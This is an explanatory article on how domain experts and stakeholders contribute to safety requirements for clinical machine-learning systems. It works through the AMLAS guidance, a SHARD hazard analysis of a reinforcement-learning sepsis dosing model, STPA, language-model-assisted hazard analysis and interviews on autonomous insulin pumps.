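# Expert and Stakeholder Input to AI Safety Requirements

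## What a safety requirement is and where expert opinion enters

A safety requirement states what a system must or must not do to keep a dangerous situation under control. Engineers write safety requirements for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and now for products built on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some requirements follow from physics or law. Many others depend on the judgement of domain experts and a wider group of stakeholders. Domain experts have working knowledge of the field where the system will run. Stakeholders include anyone who uses, runs or regulates the system or is affected by it, such as patients.

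Such judgements are hard in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they still disagree about how to balance them. Researchers at Imperial College London built a proof-of-concept system, the AI Clinician, that recommends a dose of each for every four-hour window of an intensive-care stay. A doctor makes the final decision.

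Harm means injury or damage to a person, such as a stroke after too much vasopressor. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm if nothing controls it. The AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states when it computes a dose. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) points out that the system could therefore recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that goes against usual practice. That sudden change is a hazard, and its risk combines the severity and likelihood of the harm. A safety requirement to control the hazard might read: "The system shall not recommend a change in vasopressor dose above a set size from one window to the next." Some risk will remain, so someone must also choose a risk acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. One possible criterion is that large dose changes occur no more often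 than in the care doctors already give.

Engineers keep a running record, called a hazard log, of hazards and their causes, controls and risk ratings. It supplies material for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes two standards for health software in England, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that deploy their products. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) notes that both standards require a clinical safety case. The manufacturers' standard, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), is active, and NHS England set a deadline of 11 September 2026 for views on how to improve both standards.

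### Why a learned model has no specification to check

The software in a pacemaker or an infusion pump has tightly defined functions, so a reviewer can check the program against its written specification. A machine learning system lacks most of that specification. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), developers replace the detailed specification with representative data.

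In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where x might be a video frame of about six million numbers and y the label "stop sign". They assume that an unknown function f links x to y. A program then adjusts a second function, h, until the loss, a measure of h's total error on the pairs, is small. Developers want h to also work on inputs outside the training data.

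Reinforcement learning needs no labels. A model tries actions, receives a reward signal, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The result is a policy, π: S → Dist(A), which assigns each state in S a probability distribution over the available actions A. Developers trained the AI Clinician on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The system sorts patients into 750 states using 48 variables, and its 25 possible actions combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The developers trained it to avoid deaths, without specifying the correct dose for any state.

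*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that developers who use machine learning no longer have to specify a system's behaviour in order to build it, but still have to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. For that they need some statement of the intention, at least for the parts where a mistake could hurt someone.

### From system requirements to model requirements

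AMLAS, the University of York's method for arguing that a learned component is safe, has six stages, and the first two deal with requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, start from safety requirements for the whole system, including acceptable risk targets, which they expect domain experts or regulations to supply. The model's safety case includes an explicit assumption that this earlier work was right, and the evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the wider system. A model's safety case can therefore be without fault and still rest on a mistaken clinical judgement made before stage 1 began.

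In stage 1, engineers decide which of the system's requirements the model must help to meet. They examine the operating environment, the other components and the people involved, because a backup sensor or a human check can reduce what the model must do. They do not yet include any machine-learning technique or metric in the requirement.

Engineers may rely too heavily on the doctor's final decision to catch a dosing adviser's errors. Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Habli and colleagues point out that doctors who work out their own answer every time gain little from the adviser, while those who accept its answer blindly provide no check. How much protection the doctor offers depends on workload and habit on a particular ward, which engineers are poorly placed to guess. An NHS supplement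 to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, accordingly recommends including healthcare professionals before stage 1, when the team identifies hazards, and again in describing the clinical pathway, setting the scope and writing the model's requirements.

Stage 2 turns the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements, which developers can build and test a model against. These always include performance (how well the model scores on the safety-related task) and robustness (how well it performs when inputs differ somewhat from the training data). The guidance illustrates this step with an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an example from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020).

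| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Object-detection component | At 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| Same component, in more detail | Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 video frames; place each within 50 centimetres of the true position |
| Bounding boxes (rectangles around people in the image) | Make each box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian |

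Each step down the table needs knowledge that the line above does not contain. Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres from a car at 60 km/h that loses about 20 km/h per second in comfortable braking on a damp road. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers about 25 metres; it would travel 50 metres in that time only if it did not slow down. The longer distance is more cautious and leaves room for a delay before braking, but they do not mention a delay in their justification. A reviewer can find this discrepancy only because they wrote down their braking assumption.

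The two documents apply the same bounding-box rule to different things. Gauerhof and colleagues apply it to the boxes that people draw when they label the data. They require each box to contain the whole person, because if a label cut off a pedestrian's arm, a model could pass the 50-centimetre test when its actual error was larger. They also cap the size of the boxes, because huge boxes would mark free road as occupied. Hawkins and colleagues present the same sentence as a requirement on the model itself. Both uses make sense, but they require different tests, and neither document explains why the cap is 10%.

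Writing down their requirements still helped Gauerhof and colleagues find several ways in which a public data set of street videos didn't meet them. It contained no people with disabilities and no British crossings, although the car was meant for British roads. In most images, the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The detector trained on this data set had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

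Robustness requirements also need expert input. The model might have to recognise a person in any pose, or across a defined range of lighting, and someone has to specify which poses and lighting the system will encounter. Paterson and colleagues set the ranges for rain, fog, glare and damaged signs in a stop-sign detector through discussions with domain experts. They also caution that a single score can rarely represent safety, yet their own example combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one average, which must be at least 0.90. They accept this only if a model that reaches the score is shown to meet the three separate requirements too. Otherwise, a good result on one kind of error could hide a dangerous result on another.

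AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, and the dosing adviser does not fit it neatly. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, leaving stage 1 unchanged. In stage 2 they look at sequences of steps, because they find it hard to call a single action in a single state safe or unsafe, and the model's requirements overlap with those of the whole system. A limit on sudden dose changes is one such requirement, since it concerns two successive recommendations. Engineers can penalise violations in the reward or track their cost separately. The wording of a requirement still matters. In the paper's example of a delivery robot, one requirement is that the robot "will not collide with the obstacle", on any given mission, "with probability of 0.1". Read literally, that permits a collision nine times in ten, but presumably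 it means a collision risk of at most 10%.

There is little evidence on how often companies follow such a path, and it is not encouraging. Laher and colleagues held three one-hour workshops with each of two healthcare manufacturers, one with a model that reads mammograms and the other with a model that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both firms accepted the idea of starting from the whole system, but neither explicitly passed system safety requirements down to its model, and both judged safety mostly by performance metrics. Two firms are too few to represent the industry, but both had products in use or ready for use.

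### Deciding how much risk to accept

None of this translation settles how much risk is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues name three sources from which a team can generally derive risk acceptance criteria:

- an existing system, with a threshold set above or below its current performance;
- existing standards for accepting safety-critical systems;
- the views of stakeholders, including domain experts and users, who understand the setting in depth.

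Stakeholders may base their opinions on a scientific understanding of the processes at work, an understanding of the legal and ethical frameworks, personal experience, or a study of similar systems and the lessons from their failures.

The comparison with an existing system looks the most objective, but someone still has to choose the benchmark. Paterson and colleagues suggest a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, based on what a careful and competent human driver would miss. The benchmark is harder to define for sepsis because doctors differ in how they treat it, nurses adjust the drugs minute by minute, and best practice has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors. "No worse than current care" therefore means little until someone specifies whose care, and in which year. Standards are of limited help because, as Laher and colleagues observe, regulators devised the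 existing frameworks for traditional, rule-based software. Much therefore depends on stakeholders' opinions.

Those opinions can reasonably conflict. Traditional treatment favours fluids, but some evidence suggests that large volumes increase deaths, and the AI Clinician generally recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received. Doctors who rely on bedside experience could set quite different limits on the same recommendation from those who rely on the newer evidence. Hawkins and colleagues offer no method for weighing the four grounds. Their document is only guidance, and it lists the grounds in an explanatory note, outside the steps they mark as required.

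Machine learning also changes when someone has to make the judgement. A doctor interprets "tolerable risk" case by case, without having to put a number on it, and is responsible for the result. Once a model takes over part of the decision, Hawkins and colleagues expect experts and developers to interpret such thresholds together at the design stage.

### The semantic gap

Even experts who agree cannot write down everything they want. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between people's implicit intentions for a system and the explicit specification engineers build from. They attribute this gap to the complexity of the setting and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

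All of these causes are present in intensive care. New treatments and new bacteria keep changing the setting. The system works only from the electronic record, while a doctor also examines the patient. Patients lose fluid in ways no device records, so the model could recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor at the bedside would see already has too much. A doctor might also disregard an implausible blood result as a probable laboratory error. The developers intended the system to treat and cure the patient, but they could specify only a preference for actions with a high predicted chance of moving the patient to a higher-scoring state.

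Doctors can describe how they generally make decisions, but Burton and colleagues caution that much of the description may be rationalisation after the fact, so asking for fuller explanations has limited value. The usual remedy is to restrict what the system does, which makes it somewhat less useful. Developers of self-driving vehicles tend to add a dedicated solution for each troublesome situation they discover. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), this makes the vehicles more and more complex and still does not close the gap in general, because there is no clear limit to the number of unusual situations. Requirements therefore need to be checked before deployment and revised afterwards.

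When experts leave out a requirement about a rare accident, machine-learning developers cannot rely on the training data to supply it. They often treat requirements as implicit in the data, and a model can pick up patterns that nobody could have put into words. But training reduces error or raises reward across all the cases together, so a few cases barely affect the total. A complication that strikes one patient in 5,000 would appear three or four times among the AI Clinician's 17,083 training patients, and a model could handle every one of those cases badly with almost no loss in its average score. Doctors also avoid doses they think are dangerous, so the records contain few examples of the harm those doses do.

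*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* similarly warns that a diagnostic system's high overall score is unlikely to hold for rare conditions if the data include too few cases of them. Someone has to name the rare event and state what the system must do about it. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment for the AI Clinician.

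## Finding hazards with clinicians in a structured workshop

Safety engineers prefer to go through a system piece by piece with a group, using the same few prompts for each piece, because a doctor who is only asked what could go wrong will answer from memory and may leave things out. The best-known method of this kind is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for process plants. They follow each flow of material through the plant and use prompts called guidewords to ask how the flow could depart from the designers' intention, for example by stopping or running backwards.

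SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a variant for computer-based systems, and it follows flows of information instead. It has five guidewords. Omission means that something intended does not happen, and commission means that something happens that nobody intended. The other three are early, late and incorrect. For a clinical system, the analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Map the clinical workflow: who does each task, and what passes from one task to the next.
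2. Apply each guideword to each flow and ask whether such a deviation could really happen.
3. Record the deviations that could hurt a patient as hazards.
4. Trace each hazard backwards through the workflow to its possible causes.
5. Rate how severe the effects on the patient would be.
6. Write requirements that control the causes.

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied all of these steps to a reinforcement-learning model closely related to the AI Clinician. A group that overlaps with the AI Clinician's researchers published the model in 2017, and it also chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

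### Mapping the workflow

The map starts with screening, where staff suspect sepsis if a patient has an early warning score above 3 and at least one red flag, such as a newly altered mental state. A doctor then proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor, sees the model's recommendation, and makes a final decision. A nurse gives the drugs and adjusts them at the bedside.

Jia and colleagues had the doctor decide before seeing the model's advice, whereas most advisory systems show the advice first. They chose this order so that a later trial could measure how much the model influences doctors. Researchers could count, for instance, how often a doctor changes a correct dose to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The team would drop the extra step once there was some trust in the model. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026)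 recommends training clinicians to make an independent first assessment for a related reason, to protect their judgement from automation bias.

Everything later depends on the mapping, because nobody can apply a guideword to a step that is missing from the map. In *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), the doctoral thesis that contains the full sepsis analysis, Jia found that clinical pathways are often weakly defined and full of implicit assumptions. The same condition can have several quite different published pathways.

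### Six hazards and an unused guideword

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers did the analysis. They limited it to vasopressors, reasoning that fluids could be handled similarly, and found six hazards. The severity ratings use a five-point NHS scale: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic.

| Guideword | Hazard | Severity |
|---|---|---|
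| Omission | No vasopressor given | Considerable |
| Commission | Unnecessary vasopressor given | Considerable |
| Incorrect | Wrong vasopressor given | Major/considerable |
| Incorrect | Wrong dose given | Considerable |
| Incorrect | Sudden change between two consecutive doses | Major/considerable |
| Late | Delay in giving vasopressor | Considerable |

The published tables include severity ratings but not likelihood, so they don't give a full risk rating. Some of the severity ratings are also questionable. For example, the team listed increased mortality among the effects of a delay, yet rated the delay no more severe than a single wrong dose.

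The sudden change is the least obvious of the six. Each of the two doses could be acceptable on its own, so a machine-learning engineer looking at the model's five vasopressor levels would see five permitted outputs and no sign that moving between them can be dangerous. Clinicians normally change the dose gradually because they know a sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, kidney failure or a heart attack. A sharp rise can cause an abnormal heart rhythm, fluid in the lungs or raised pressure in the skull, and a change in either direction can lead to a stroke. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life measured in seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost at once.

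Jia and colleagues do not record who contributed what. They cite published sources for these dangers, so an engineer could have looked them up, but only after someone had thought to ask about two doses in a row.

Clinical knowledge also led the team to leave out the guideword "early", because researchers were still investigating whether patients with sepsis benefit from getting vasopressors sooner. A deviation is a departure from what people intend, and there was no settled view of when vasopressors should be given. An engineer working alone might well have listed early vasopressors as a hazard and written a requirement against what could turn out to be the better treatment.

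Dropping the guideword, however, left timing out of the analysis. According to the SEP-1 review, the AI Clinician's policy involved earlier or higher vasopressor use than usual care, so timing is one of the areas where a model of this type is most likely to differ from doctors' decisions. An open entry in the hazard log, with a note to return to it when the trials reported, would have kept the question under review.

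### From nineteen causes to six requirements

To find causes, the team started at the bedside and worked backward. For each activity, they asked what could go wrong within it and what errors could come from the activity before. For example, a sudden rise in dose could begin with laboratory results that belong to another patient. The model processes the wrong data and recommends a sharply higher dose, the doctor accepts the recommendation, and the nurse gives the dose. A deviation can also change type between activities. If the model produces no recommendation, which is an omission, the doctor may still make a decision, but late.

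Jia's thesis treats a sudden drop and a sudden rise separately and lists 21 causes. The published paper merges them into 19.

| Where the cause arises | Causes of a sudden dose change |
|---|---|
| Giving the drug (1–6) | Kinked line; pump failure; line not connected to the patient; drug never added to the syringe or bag, leaving only saline; nurse prepares the wrong dose; nurse adjusts the dose badly |
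| Final decision (7–9) | Doctor does not check the current dose; doctor carries through a sharp change of their own; doctor accepts a sharp change from the model, for example because of automation bias |
| Design of the model (10–14) | Inputs do not describe the patient well enough; reward is too coarse; cost function is unsuitable; settings are poorly tuned; training data are unsuitable |
| Data reaching the model (15–19) | Corrupted data; another patient's data entered; wrong values entered, for example in the wrong units; another patient's test results; incorrect test results |

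Only five of the 19 causes concern the design of the model. A team that looked only at the model would have missed the syringe of plain saline, a mistake that can happen when staff change bags or syringes. The workshop had no nurse, although six of the causes arise while nurses are giving the drug. A nurse might have identified more such causes.

The five design causes (10 to 14) are also the vaguest, and would read much the same for almost any reinforcement-learning system. Jia explains that SHARD works at the level of the workflow, where people can say what each step is for. Inside a neural network, an analyst can't follow a meaningful flow, and a single artificial neuron does too little for any guideword to fit. The team therefore had to rely on what machine-learning engineers know about how such models generally go wrong.

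The team then looked for the point where the model's output reaches the doctor. The dangerous failure there is a recommendation to change the dose sharply, and the requirements for the model are all meant to prevent it.

| Requirement | What it demands | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose are close to clinicians' practice | The sharp recommendation itself |
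| R1 | The model's inputs are sufficient for controlling sudden changes | 10 |
| R2 | The reward recognises the desired clinical outcome | 11 |
| R3 | The cost function penalises hazardous behaviour | 12 |
| R4 | Developers tune the settings on separate validation data | 13 |
| R5 | Developers select patients by a recognised definition of sepsis | 14 |

R4 and R5 are easy to check, but they concern good development practice more than safety. R1 to R3 depend on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", so a tester can't measure them as written. R0 is the most useful requirement because it compares the model with existing care and can be tested once someone defines "sudden" and "close" numerically.

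The team relied on other controls for causes outside the model. Better screens for entering data could prevent some mix-ups, a pump alarm guards against a kinked line, and nurses can check with the doctor if an order worries them. The team drew these controls in bow-tie diagrams, which place causes on one side of an undesirable event, consequences on the other, and barriers in between. The diagrams let clinicians and software engineers see each other's safeguards on one page.

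### Testing the model against the hazard

The model's five vasopressor levels have typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors usually consider anything over 0.5 a high dose and rarely exceed 1.0. Jia and colleagues defined a dose change as hazardous if it exceeds 0.75 between consecutive four-hour windows, which they equate with a jump between no drug and the top level.

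They then took the records of 2,160 patients, which the developers had kept out of training, and found each patient's largest change under the doctors' actual treatment and under the model's recommendations.

| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of patients | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

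The estimated rewards come from Jia's thesis and rest on a statistical model of how patients respond, because trying the policies on real patients would be unethical. By that measure the original model looked much better than the doctors, but the score did not reflect that the model would recommend a dangerous jump for one patient in three. The team found the problem because workshop participants had named the hazard and someone then counted how often it occurred. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the method is worth the effort.

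Jia and colleagues made two changes. The original model saw the patient's current state but not how a new dose compared with the last one, so they added the relative change in dose as an input. They also added a penalty to the cost function that training minimises:

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the model's estimate of the total future reward from giving dose a to a patient in state s, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The first term measures the error in that estimate, and the second penalizes extreme estimates. Both were in the original model, and only the third term is new. V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous one. The third term is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

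The modified model made large jumps for 77.5% fewer patients than the original, and the team concluded that it met R0. That conclusion is generous, because the model still jumped for almost three times as many patients as the doctors did, and R0 didn't specify how close was close enough. The new term only penalizes jumps, so some remain. A hard limit would have removed them all, but it would also have blocked large changes for patients who needed them, and the 3% of patients for whom the doctors made large jumps may include some of these. The modification also removed about three-quarters of the original model's estimated advantage over the doctors. Whether fewer jumps justify that loss is a clinical question, and the estimate of the loss depends on a reward that the developers designed.

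The threshold also has weaknesses. A move from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it just passes on these typical values. The four-hour windows are long for a drug that acts within minutes. A nurse could safely spread a large recommended change over the window, and an abrupt change within a window would not show up. Jia acknowledges there is no "right" time step and chose four hours partly to allow comparison with the original work.

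Jia and colleagues developed the safety argument through to evidence for only one of the six hazards. Their safety case marks the arguments for the other five, and for fluids, as still to be developed.

Systems of this kind have since made little progress towards clinical use. The SEP-1 review found that most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment in sepsis was still retrospective, and that the lack of prospective randomised trials was a major barrier to adopting "AI clinicians". Researchers have kept building models from old records. *ABC'S of AI* discusses the 2025 OVISS study, which used data from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, and projected 19% lower odds of death if doctors had followed the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* applies the approach to fluids and vasopressors during surgery, and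 *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to steroids. For fluids and vasopressors, the SEP-1 review now recommends systems that work within explicit limits, offer a range of doses and leave a clinician in charge. Designers will need a hazard analysis to know which limits to set.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

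System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that people want to prevent. It treats a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, if a controller acts on a wrong picture of the situation. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives the example of the Texas City oil refinery, the site of a fatal explosion in 2005. Safety there depended on operators acting correctly and in time, but their procedures were inadequate and their control board did not give them accurate information.

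Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to software that analyses medical images and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to check. They worked in four steps:

1. They named four losses, such as harm to the patient, and five hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is automation bias, and another is its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which a clinician dismisses the machine's advice.
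2. They drew the control structure, with five actions that pass between clinician and software. The software provides a diagnosis, for example, and the clinician verifies it.
3. For each action they asked whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to carry it out wrongly, to do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue too long. This produced 12 unsafe control actions, including a clinician who does not adequately verify a diagnosis.
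4. They looked for reasons why each unsafe action might occur and found 22 "loss scenarios". In one, the software gives a technically correct explanation that doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it.

The questions in step 3 resemble SHARD's guidewords, but in STPA analysts apply them to what a person or machine does to control the situation, then ask what that controller believed at the time. Hagiwara and colleagues rate STPA as "explicit" in modelling how people and AI interact, and HAZOP and SHARD as only "moderate". They did not compare the methods on one system, but the sepsis study lends their view some support. The sepsis team gave automation bias as an example within cause 9 but did not analyse why a busy doctor might give in to it. The nearest match to algorithm aversion is cause 8, in which the doctor carries through a sharp change of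 their own, and the team set that cause aside.

The sepsis study was better at producing testable requirements. Hagiwara and colleagues turned their first hazard into the constraint that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system. No developer can build that constraint into a system, and it places the duty on the clinician, whom the design should be helping. They also excluded data quality and algorithm failures from their analysis, although these account for about half of the causes that Jia and colleagues found.

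They did propose one measurable warning sign. Different techniques for showing which parts of an image influenced a diagnosis can disagree, and low agreement could prompt the clinician to look again. On 40 images of skin lesions, two such techniques had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hagiwara and colleagues count anything up to 0.4 as low, so the warning would appear for nearly every image, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Their example of a case that deserves a second look scored 0.363, well above the average. They have built a prototype but have not yet studied clinicians using it.

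### Language models as helpers

These workshops need people hospitals can hardly spare, so several groups have tested whether language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, could do some of the work.

Early attempts to have language models carry out the whole HAZOP process went badly. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of an industrial plant's pipes and instruments and had each produce a complete HAZOP worksheet. The worksheets closely resembled an expert's, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Most of the proposed safeguards were procedures for people to follow.

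Language models had similar trouble with STPA. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to consider the system as a whole and did not follow up their own earlier answers, a serious fault because each step of STPA builds on the one before. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, tried ChatGPT on an emergency brake and an electricity system. They also found it unreliable without human intervention, but concluded that with careful design it could outperform human experts.

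Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the reported error rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would err.

The most informative test in medicine used models to add to an existing expert analysis. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied a web-based tool that plans radiotherapy automatically. Failure mode and effects analysis identifies how each step of a process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Two earlier expert studies of the tool had found 68 and 290 possible failures. Team members, all with at least three years' experience of the tool, questioned four language models and collected 190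 suggestions. They threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier studies had not listed.

Three of the 79 scored above 125, the team's threshold for high risk, and all three were about responsibility. In the worst, which scored 360, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. In another, everyone silently leaves a task to someone else. In the third, nobody at the hospital is assigned to check the outlines the software draws on the patient's scan.

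It is less clear how much the language models contributed. Nair and colleagues list a failure to perform necessary quality checks as new, although one of the earlier studies had already listed such a failure. They make a fine distinction between the two, attributing theirs to confusion over roles and the earlier one to too much trust in automation. They also had no comparison group. Experienced staff might have found many of the same failures by spending the same hours on a third round of brainstorming without a language model.

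The models were much worse at judging how serious the risks were. Their risk priority numbers averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the highest-scoring version of each duplicate. Even so, a hospital that relied on the models' scores would have had far more apparent emergencies than its staff could handle.

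*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found recurring faults: missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, and weak countermeasures. The missed rare hazards matter most because training data also contain few rare events, a gap the workshop is supposed to fill. Few of the 90 papers dealt directly with medical devices.

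A language model could quite possibly have supplied the medical facts that the consultant brought to the sepsis workshop. The dangers of abrupt dose changes and the dispute over early vasopressors are both in the published literature, and a current model might well mention them. The consultant's knowledge of local practice would be harder to replace. When Nair and colleagues showed their highest-scoring failures to two groups of users in South Africa, the clinicians agreed that staff could grow complacent, but explained that in their hospitals physicists check each plan and a radiation oncologist reviews it again. They considered some of the other failures unlikely for similar reasons, and raised the accidental export of the wrong plan as a practical concern. A language model can consider such details only if someone has written them down and given it the document. Gangopadhyay and colleagues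 note a similar problem with devices, where much of the important information is in private design files and complaint records. They want every suggestion to link to its evidence, and a qualified expert to accept or reject it and record why.

Whether experts work before or after the model may matter as much as the quality of the model. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that experts who read a machine's analysis first tend to think within its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the whole job. In Siddique's model these four effects multiply, so if each left an expert with 80% of their ability to find hazards, the expert would end up with about 41%. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument is theoretical, with no experiment on safety engineers behind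 it. But it fits what psychologists know about automation bias, and it suggests a precaution that is easy to follow, which is to have experts finish their own list before they ask a model what is missing, or to have both work separately and merge the results. Nair and colleagues came close to this. Experts had finished both earlier studies before the models made any suggestions. The team then removed whatever those studies had already listed and scored the rest without reviewing the models' scores.

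## Interviews and observation of everyday clinical work

The workflow map in a guideword workshop usually shows how the work is supposed to go. Safety researchers call this "work as imagined" and call what staff actually do "work as done". The two often differ for good reasons. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses in an English intensive-care unit who are supposed to check that the point where a line enters the body is in good condition. They sometimes use an entry point that shows early signs of infection, because delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

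Such workarounds seldom come up in meetings. Staff learn them on the job and rarely spell them out, and Furniss and colleagues suspect that people feel uncomfortable admitting to them. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge that they cannot fully put into words. For example, a nurse may see at a glance that a patient is getting worse but be unable to list the signs.

Departures from procedure are common, but many do no harm. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and Blandford, 2018) cites an American study of several hospitals that found a high overall rate of infusion errors but few that could have hurt a patient. A requirement that only enforces the written procedure could therefore prevent little harm and block some useful workarounds. Engineers have to ask staff about their work, or watch it, to find out which departures matter.

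### An insulin pump at three levels of automation

The SAM project did some interviews and some observation at a hospital in the English Midlands. It examined the use of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, and what would happen if software took over more of the nurse's work. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the project studied the whole clinical system, not just the technology.

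Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) wrote a scenario for the interviews in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* about a 68-year-old person with type 2 diabetes who has developed sepsis after pneumonia and needs insulin through a drip. They chose insulin because most people understand blood sugar and the clinical protocol is fairly simple.

| Task | Manual (current practice) | Automated | Autonomous |
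|---|---|---|---|
| Checking patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | Nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand | Barcodes | Barcodes |
| Starting the infusion | Nurse enters the programme and limits, then presses start | Pump programmes itself and starts without a final human confirmation | As automated |
| Choosing the protocol | Nurse follows the clinical protocol | Pump follows a pre-programmed protocol | Pump picks the best fit for the patient, then adapts it |
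| Changing the rate | Nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate | Pump calls the nurse if known factors, such as steroids, may make the protocol ineffective | Pump measures blood sugar continuously and changes the rate in advance, within preset limits |

Between May and November 2019, the team interviewed four former intensive-care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people from regulation and standards. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes.

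All four patients valued nurses for their company and their help with non-medical needs. One expected the machines to do "a damned good job" but would still have felt lost without a person there. Another said that many people accept whatever the NHS approves. Patients' acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a pump is safe, because it rests partly on their belief that someone else has checked it.

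Several participants expected automation to free nurses' time. An intensive-care nurse disagreed: "I don't spend ten minutes just looking at my pumps." She checked them while assessing the patient, so an autonomous pump would save her only seconds. It would also give her one fewer occasion to look at the patient. She added that some of what guides her decisions cannot be quantified.

Other staff worried that colleagues would forget how to calculate doses and adjust infusions, or would glance at the pump and assume all was well. They also asked who would be responsible for a death. One staff member listed what an insulin model would need to account for: steroids, adrenaline, the start or end of feeding, and whether the patient's other drugs come dissolved in sugar solution or saline. The sepsis workshop had required only that a model's inputs be "sufficient", and this list covers much of what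 that would mean for insulin.

Developers and regulators talked more about process. One developer compared the nurse's future role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room. The same developer wanted data from hospitals after a sale but wondered who would pay for it. This developer also wanted regulators to accept products that change after approval. A regulator asked how developers had cleaned the training data, what biases remained, and what would happen after a false or missed alarm. The four groups' concerns overlapped so little that a team that left out one group would probably have missed most of that group's concerns.

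### From a remark to a requirement

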